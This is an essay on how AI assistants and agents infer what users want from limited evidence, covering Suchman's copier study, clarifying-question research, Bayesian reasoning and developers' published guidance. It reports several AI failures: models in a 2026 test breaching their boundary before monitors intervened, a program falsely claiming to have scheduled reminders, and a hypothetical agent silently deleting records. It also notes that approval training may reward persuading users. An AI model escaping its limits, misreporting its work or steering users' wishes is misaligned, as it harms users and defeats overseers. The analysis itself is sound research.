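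One participant said they would never have installed Gumbo without knowing and trusting the researcher. Others soon stopped thinking about it. One worried at first about what to say in front of it but stopped worrying after a day. These users had consented to a program that saw far more of them than the copier could see of its users, and some forgot it was there.

### When the instructions leave something out

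Many assistants now do more than reply. A language model working as an agent can open files, run programs and change things over many steps, usually after a short instruction. It can find out for itself some of what a chat assistant would need to ask, but not what the user had in mind and didn't write down anywhere.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2025) tested this with software repairs. They started from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problem reports from software projects, and made a version in which the reports lacked information needed for the repair. They looked separately at whether an agent could tell that something was missing, asked a useful question, and made good use of the reply. The models had trouble telling complete reports from incomplete ones. When they did interact with the user on incomplete reports, they obtained vital information and performed up to 74%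 better than agents that worked without interaction. That is the largest gain, so it doesn't show how much a typical model would gain from asking.

The original set of reports is now much less trusted. *SWE-bench Verified* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes how OpenAI concluded in February 2026 that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training, and that many of the hardest had faulty tests. An agent that remembers a problem may not need the missing details, which would make questions look less useful than they are. Faulty tests could make any repair look worse. These faults are less likely to explain the difficulty of recognising an incomplete report, which matches what RIFTS found in ordinary chats.

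Someone who hands over a job doesn't want to answer twenty questions about it, so asking more isn't always better. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measures how much different kinds of missing information affect an agent's success at software tasks, and uses the results to train a model to ask about the kinds that matter most. Zhang and colleagues tried a similar remedy on factual questions. Such training can teach an agent what missing information usually matters in a kind of task, but an unusual user may care about something else.

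### When the user can't see the machine's work

Suppose Nora also keeps the membership list for a choir. She asks an agent to tidy the dates and remove duplicates, then goes to make coffee. The agent reads all 400 rows, which she has never done.

| What the agent does | What Nora reads | What only Nora knows |
|---|---|---|
| It finds 30 dates like 03/04/2019 and treats them all as 3 April | All dates now use the same format | The previous secretary was American and put the month first |
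| It finds two entries for J. Harris at one address and deletes the second | Six duplicates removed | John and Jane Harris are married |

Both lines of the report accurately describe what the agent did to the file, and the list looks better than before. As with the copier's displays, everything Nora reads fits her belief that the job has gone well. But the copier couldn't detect something its user had done, whereas here the user didn't see something the agent did. She could discover the problem only by comparing the old list with the new one or by learning that Jane Harris has stopped getting letters.

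The reversal isn't complete, because the agent has the whole file but lacks Nora's knowledge of the Harrises, and she doesn't realize that this knowledge matters. Either could have started the repair, the agent by asking whether the two entries were the same person before deleting one, or Nora by asking for a list of the deletions.

Nora's position is better than the copier's in one way. Software can keep a complete log of an agent's actions, whereas no record of Jean's glances and remarks existed until Suchman set up a camera. But somebody has to read the log, and an agent can produce more in a few minutes than its user could check in a day. A summary written by the same agent will contain its assumptions. Whether the user catches a mistake then depends largely on her own skill. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, makes a similar point about people who write software by describing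 what they want to a language model. An experienced developer will get a sound program, while a novice may get one that looks right but fails on inspection, though both use the same model.

In a security incident that Fenoglio also discusses, the people in charge had the limited view. OpenAI announced the incident, which involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, on 21 July 2026. During a test, models pursuing a narrow goal combined security weaknesses in a way nobody had foreseen and got past the boundary set for them before the people monitoring them intervened.

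### Can anyone hold the machine to what it says?

Fenoglio, a computer scientist at University College London, argues that the basic asymmetry has nothing to do with how much a machine can perceive. He starts from the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of assertion. If a friend tells Nora that there is no paper behind the rear cover, the friend takes on a commitment. Nora can ask how her friend knows, point out that the claim doesn't fit what her friend said earlier, and trust her less if it turns out to be false. People keep track of one another's commitments in this way, and on Brandom's account that is what gives their statements meaning.

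A language model produces sentences that people treat as statements, but according to Fenoglio it takes on no commitments. In every exchange between a person and a model, he says, only the person enforces standards of correctness, only people answer for the consequences, and the model's output counts for something in human affairs only if someone takes it up. He argues that a more capable model doesn't change this, though its more convincing sentences make the difference between the person and the model easier to forget.

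Showing that a model behaves responsibly would not refute Fenoglio. His criterion is whether others can challenge and penalise the speaker within a shared practice, and he says openly that no evidence about behaviour could satisfy it. This also limits what his argument can explain. The copier, Nora's chat assistant and an imaginary assistant that could see everything she does all meet his three conditions, so the conditions can't explain why Jean got stuck, or why Nora could have got out of trouble by typing one sentence. If the copier's program had been able to follow the remark "Not anymore", it would have displayed the right instruction without anyone needing to hold it accountable. Suchman's asymmetry of access shrinks when a machine receives more information, even if Fenoglio's stays the same.

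Fenoglio's first condition is also less firm than he suggests. An agent that writes a program can test it and discard it if the tests fail, with no person involved. Fenoglio can answer that people set the goal and decide whether passing the tests is enough. But people who have the final say may not be able to judge well. Participants in the Oxford trial were free to reject a chatbot's advice, and they often couldn't tell good advice from bad.

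Accountability does make a difference when a machine reports on its own work. Gumbo told one participant that it had scheduled reminders so that he could discreetly follow a basketball game at work, but it had no access to any notification system and had scheduled nothing. A colleague would have had a reason to check before saying this, because he would have had to face the participant afterwards. Seeing more of the participant's screen wouldn't have prevented the false report. A connection to the calendar would have, as would a rule that the program must confirm an action before reporting it. Developers can also penalise false reports in training. These measures can make false reports less common, but they don't make the program answerable for those that remain.

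Fenoglio makes a useful practical point that an incident like the one at Hugging Face doesn't transfer responsibility from people to machines, because people chose the goal, set the permissions and designed the boundary that failed. But answering for an action requires finding out what happened, and Fenoglio accepts that agents can act faster than people can follow. He treats this as a containment problem that doesn't change who is accountable. People do remain accountable in principle, but that does little for someone like Jane Harris if nobody can trace why her name disappeared.

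His argument rules out a machine acquiring this standing through its own abilities, but he doesn't say whether future institutions could grant it. People already hold companies to their promises. A company isn't a person, but it has people inside it and money that a court can take. An AI system would need some equivalent before a penalty could affect it, and a better camera wouldn't provide one.

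## What does limited access imply for inferring what a user wants?

A machine has to infer what the user wants from the evidence it receives, whether that is a sensor reading, a typed sentence or a screenshot. Probability theory sets a limit on how much the machine can infer from that evidence. It explains why a cleverer program could not have discovered the missing two pages from the copier's sensors, and when it is worth asking the user a question. But this approach assumes that the user has a settled intention, and Suchman's account of action gives reasons to doubt that.

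### Two intentions, one trace

Suppose the machine has a list of things the user might intend. Each has a prior, which is its probability before the machine receives anything from this user. Each also has a likelihood, which is the probability that someone with that intention would leave the trace the machine received. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence, combines them. For two intentions, A and B, it comes to this:

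odds of A against B after the trace = odds before the trace × (likelihood of the trace under A ÷ likelihood of the trace under B)

If both intentions are equally likely to produce the trace, the ratio of those two probabilities is 1, and the odds between the intentions don't change. More computing can't help, because any calculation starts from the same trace in both cases. The data-processing inequality is a general theorem in information theory to this effect.

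A more capable machine may have a better prior because it has learned from more users, and it may pick up differences between traces that a cruder program ignores. But when two intentions leave the same trace, only the prior can give it a reason to favour one over the other.

Invented numbers can illustrate the case of the woman who loaded the first of her three pages. Suppose 1,000 users each put one sheet in the document handler. The sheet is the whole document for 800 of them and the first of several pages for the other 200, so the priors are 0.8 and 0.2. Suppose also that when the copies come out, half of the users with more pages say something like "So it made four of the first?", and 1 in 100 of the others do.

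| What the machine receives | Users with one page | Users with more pages | Chance of more pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| A signal that there is paper in the handler | 800 | 200 | 20% |
| The signal and the remark | 8 | 100 | 93% |

The sensor gives the same signal for all 1,000 users, so it doesn't help identify which of them have more pages. A sheet counter wouldn't help either, because it would register one sheet for each of them. The remark is strong evidence because users with more pages are 50 times as likely to make it as the others.

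The program could also use the number of pages the user enters when describing the job. Suppose everyone with one page enters 1, and so do half of the 200 others, because they think the copier takes one page at a time. A user who enters 3 must then have more than one page. But those who enter 1 include 800 users with one page and 100 with more, so the chance that such a user has more than one page falls from 20% to 11%. The program would then favour the wrong answer more strongly for the users who had misunderstood.

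The calculation also works only if the right intention is among the candidates. The copier's designer wrote "all of your originals" for any user on any occasion, as Suchman points out, and relied on each user to apply "all" to her own pages. The program then treated whatever was in the handler as all of them. In effect, it gave the possibility of more pages a prior of zero, so no evidence could have made that possibility more probable. Even if the program could have processed the user's remark, someone would first have had to add that possibility to the candidates.

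A language model has a large advantage here because nobody has to list users' possible intentions beforehand. It can still fail to account for the right one, which has the same effect as leaving it off a list.

### When is a question worth asking?

Suppose a wrong guess causes the user 10 units of trouble and answering a question causes 1. If the machine's best guess has a chance p of being wrong, guessing causes 10 × p units of trouble on average, so asking is less trouble once p passes 0.1.

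Before the remark, the program's best guess is that the document has one page, and that guess is wrong 20% of the time. The average penalty is 2 for guessing and 1 for asking, so the program should ask. After the remark, its best guess is that there are more pages, which is wrong only 7% of the time, so it should skip the question and tell her to load all the pages together.

This simple rule leaves out several things, including that some users can't answer. If only half of them give a useful answer, a question prevents only half as many mistakes, and asking is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 0.2. The woman at the copier could easily have said how many pages she had, but Nora could not have said whether there was a scrap of paper behind her printer's rear cover, because she hadn't found the cover.

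People also tire of repeated questions and stop reading them. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how it wants its models to behave, too many requests to confirm trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". Someone who always clicks yes gives the same answer whatever she intends, so the question takes up her time without giving the machine any information about what she wants.

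Mistakes also vary in how much harm they do, and a machine can sometimes reduce that harm without improving its guess. If the agent that tidied Nora's choir list had moved the six supposed duplicates to a separate sheet, restoring Jane Harris would have taken a moment. If that reduced the harm of a wrong guess from 10 to 2, asking would be worthwhile only when the guess was more likely wrong than right. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks an assistant to unsubscribe from newsletters she doesn't read and delete old promotional emails. In the reply OpenAI recommends, the assistant offers to show her the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotional emails, so that she can get them back.

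### What developers tell their models

OpenAI gives its models a general instruction close to the calculation above, which is to "weigh the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user". They should first look for the missing information in the conversation, the user's files or the web, and ask only if they are still uncertain. Unless a mistake would be too serious or the task is too unclear, they should usually make an attempt and tell the user what information would improve it.

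OpenAI also specifies a prior. A model should generally assume that users want what "an average, reasonable human being" would want. The company's examples show how it expects the balance to come out:

| What the user asks | What OpenAI wants the model to do |
|---|---|
| Which colleges are popular in Rochester | Answer for Rochester, New York, and invite a correction if the user meant another Rochester |
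| Who is on the Giants' roster | Ask which of three teams she means, unless it remembers that she follows one of them |
| For help with a Valentine's card for her husband | Ask about the tone and any special memories |
| For some Python code in JavaScript, with no other text | Choose where the code will run and note the choice in a comment inside the code |
| What the pill in a blurry photograph is for | Explain that the label is unreadable and ask for the name |

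The answers to the Rochester and Giants questions differ because OpenAI evidently expects most people who ask about Rochester to mean the New York city, while no single Giants team is likely enough to be a safe guess. With the pill, the assistant needs to ask a clarifying question because a wrong guess could hurt someone.

A model that assumes the most common meaning gets the best results on average, but its mistakes fall on the same people every time. Someone in Rochester, Minnesota, would get answers about the wrong Rochester whenever she left out the state. If the model states its assumption, she can correct it, though everyone has to read one more sentence.

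Anthropic's guidance depends less on rules. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write that the company's models should interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several to choose from, while someone who wants her essay to flow better probably doesn't want its content changed. The model should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous and not assume too much about what the user "really" wants.

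That instruction has the same weakness as the copier's list of intentions, because a model that has considered only one meaning of a request will not recognize it as ambiguous and will have no reason to ask. The models that Zhang and colleagues trained told ambiguous questions from clear ones barely better than chance, which suggests that this is a problem in practice.

Both companies present these documents as aims. OpenAI states that its released models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*, and it lets developers and users override the guidance on asking questions. The assistants in the chat logs from 2023 and 2024 hardly ever asked any. Companies also have a commercial reason to limit questions. In March 2026, OpenAI promoted GPT-5.4 in its *Model Release Notes* as delivering what users ask for "with less back and forth". Fewer questions help users if the model has become better at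 working out what they mean. Otherwise, users will find the same mistakes later, after the work is done.

### What if the user hasn't decided?

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) studies how to get people to reveal what they want, given that their preferences are fuzzy and they "lack perfect introspection". It compares three ways of turning preferences into instructions for a model: the user writes a prompt, the user judges examples that the model selects, or the model asks open-ended questions. It reports that an interactive conversation can overcome many of the problems with prompts and examples.

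*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) belongs to the same line of research. In such work, a good question is one that people with different intentions would answer differently. At the copier, "How many pages do you have?" would have been a good question, but "Are you ready to copy?" would not, because everyone would have said yes.

More recent work is more selective about what to ask, as in *Asking What Matters*, or replaces most questions with screenshots, as in the general user model. In all of this research, the user has a preference, and the machine succeeds when its estimate matches that preference.

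Suchman's account of plans casts doubt on that picture. She thinks vagueness suits a plan, because the details depend partly on how other people respond. In her view, the cognitive scientists she opposed saw this vagueness as a fault and tried to fix it by adding detail.

Suchman quotes Emanuel Schegloff on how an audience can change a lecture. If listeners wrinkle their brows, the lecturer may go back over the point, and if they nod, she may go on to a subtler one than she had planned. An interviewer could not have found out beforehand that she would make the subtler point, because she didn't yet intend to.

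Something similar may happen with the Valentine's card. OpenAI wants the assistant to ask whether the card should be romantic, funny or a mix. A woman may know the answer, or she may have no view until she reads a draft line and realises that it sounds nothing like her and her partner. In the second case, two short, contrasting openings would help her more than a question. OpenAI's objection to sending one generic card is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to offering two different openings.

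A Bayesian can account for this by letting the user's intention change during the conversation and treating the machine's replies as one cause of the change. But an estimate that matches the user's intention is no longer enough to count as success, because the machine could produce the match by persuading the user to want what it had already written. Developers who train a model on users' approval may reward this unintentionally. Askell and colleagues suggest a better standard in a related case, accepting a user's reliance on the model if she "would endorse" it on reflection. The same test could apply to wishes that an assistant helped to form, though a chat log would rarely show whether the user would endorse them on reflection.

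Suchman's challenge has less force for the copier than for the card. The woman with three pages wanted four copies of each before she touched the machine, and she still wanted them when it stopped responding. Jean and her partner wanted two-sided copies throughout, and only the right description of the job changed. For errands like these, it makes sense to treat the user's goal as a fixed fact that the machine doesn't know. That assumption is much weaker when someone wants help with a speech or is deciding whether to leave a job.

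Some preferences are settled but hard to learn by asking. Askell and colleagues describe standards that a user might not mention even if asked about her goals, such as keeping a program in the language it is already written in. She will probably notice such a preference only when an assistant violates it, so the assistant would learn more by showing her a draft than by asking a question.

An experiment could help to distinguish preferences that drafts reveal from preferences that drafts create. Researchers could give people the same task with randomly chosen first drafts and compare the final versions they approve. If drafts only reveal what people already want, the final versions should be similar regardless of the first draft. If drafts shape what people want, the final versions should differ, although they would also differ if tired people accepted the first adequate draft. In both cases,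 the user changes her request as she works, and *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* found that leading models handled such changes badly.

### What a machine can do about it

The machine can try to get evidence that distinguishes between the user's possible intentions, either by asking the user or by looking elsewhere. It can also show its guess, or the limits of its information, clearly enough for the user to correct it.

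| Option | What it might have looked like at the copier | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | "Does your document have more pages?" | The most, though often with simulated users |
| State the assumption | "Making four copies of a one-page document" | The Excel experts learned to do something similar, without a comparison group |
| Look for independent evidence | Detecting "page 1 of 3" printed on the sheet | A few small studies of how well programs guess from recorded activity |
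| Show what the machine can't detect | "This copier can't tell whether you have loaded every page" | Very little, though Bellotti and Edwards argued for it in 2001 |

Tests of asking users questions, such as *Ambig-SWE*, have shown the clearest gains. But the simulated users in Zhang and colleagues' training always knew which answer they wanted, so such tests can't show how much questions help people who are unsure.

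Stating an assumption helps the user catch a mistake only if the statement would be false when the guess is wrong. The copier's message that the copies had been made was true whether the user had one page or three, whereas "four copies of a one-page document" would have been false in her case. Like the machine, the user is inferring from a trace, so she too needs evidence that differs between the two possibilities.

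OpenAI's advice to make an attempt first has a drawback, since models that answered too soon in Laban and colleagues' tests seemed to stick to their first guesses. An assistant could avoid some of this by stating its assumptions before starting work. GPT-5.4 Thinking does something like this, as it can show a plan at the start so the user can redirect it while it works. OpenAI's release notes include no figures on how often users do so.

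Other evidence helps only if it is independent of the mistake. If Nora said ten times that no paper was stuck, the assistant would still be relying on her one look inside the front. A photograph of the back of the printer would add new information, but she would have to know to take one.

People often don't know what a machine has failed to receive. When ChatGPT drops part of a long conversation, for example, OpenAI acknowledges that the user "may not be aware of this truncation". In August 2026, the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the *Model Spec*. A general warning that an assistant can't see the user's surroundings probably does little, since the user already knows that and can't tell which detail matters. Nora would have known exactly what to report if she had been told, "This advice assumes that you have looked behind the rear cover."
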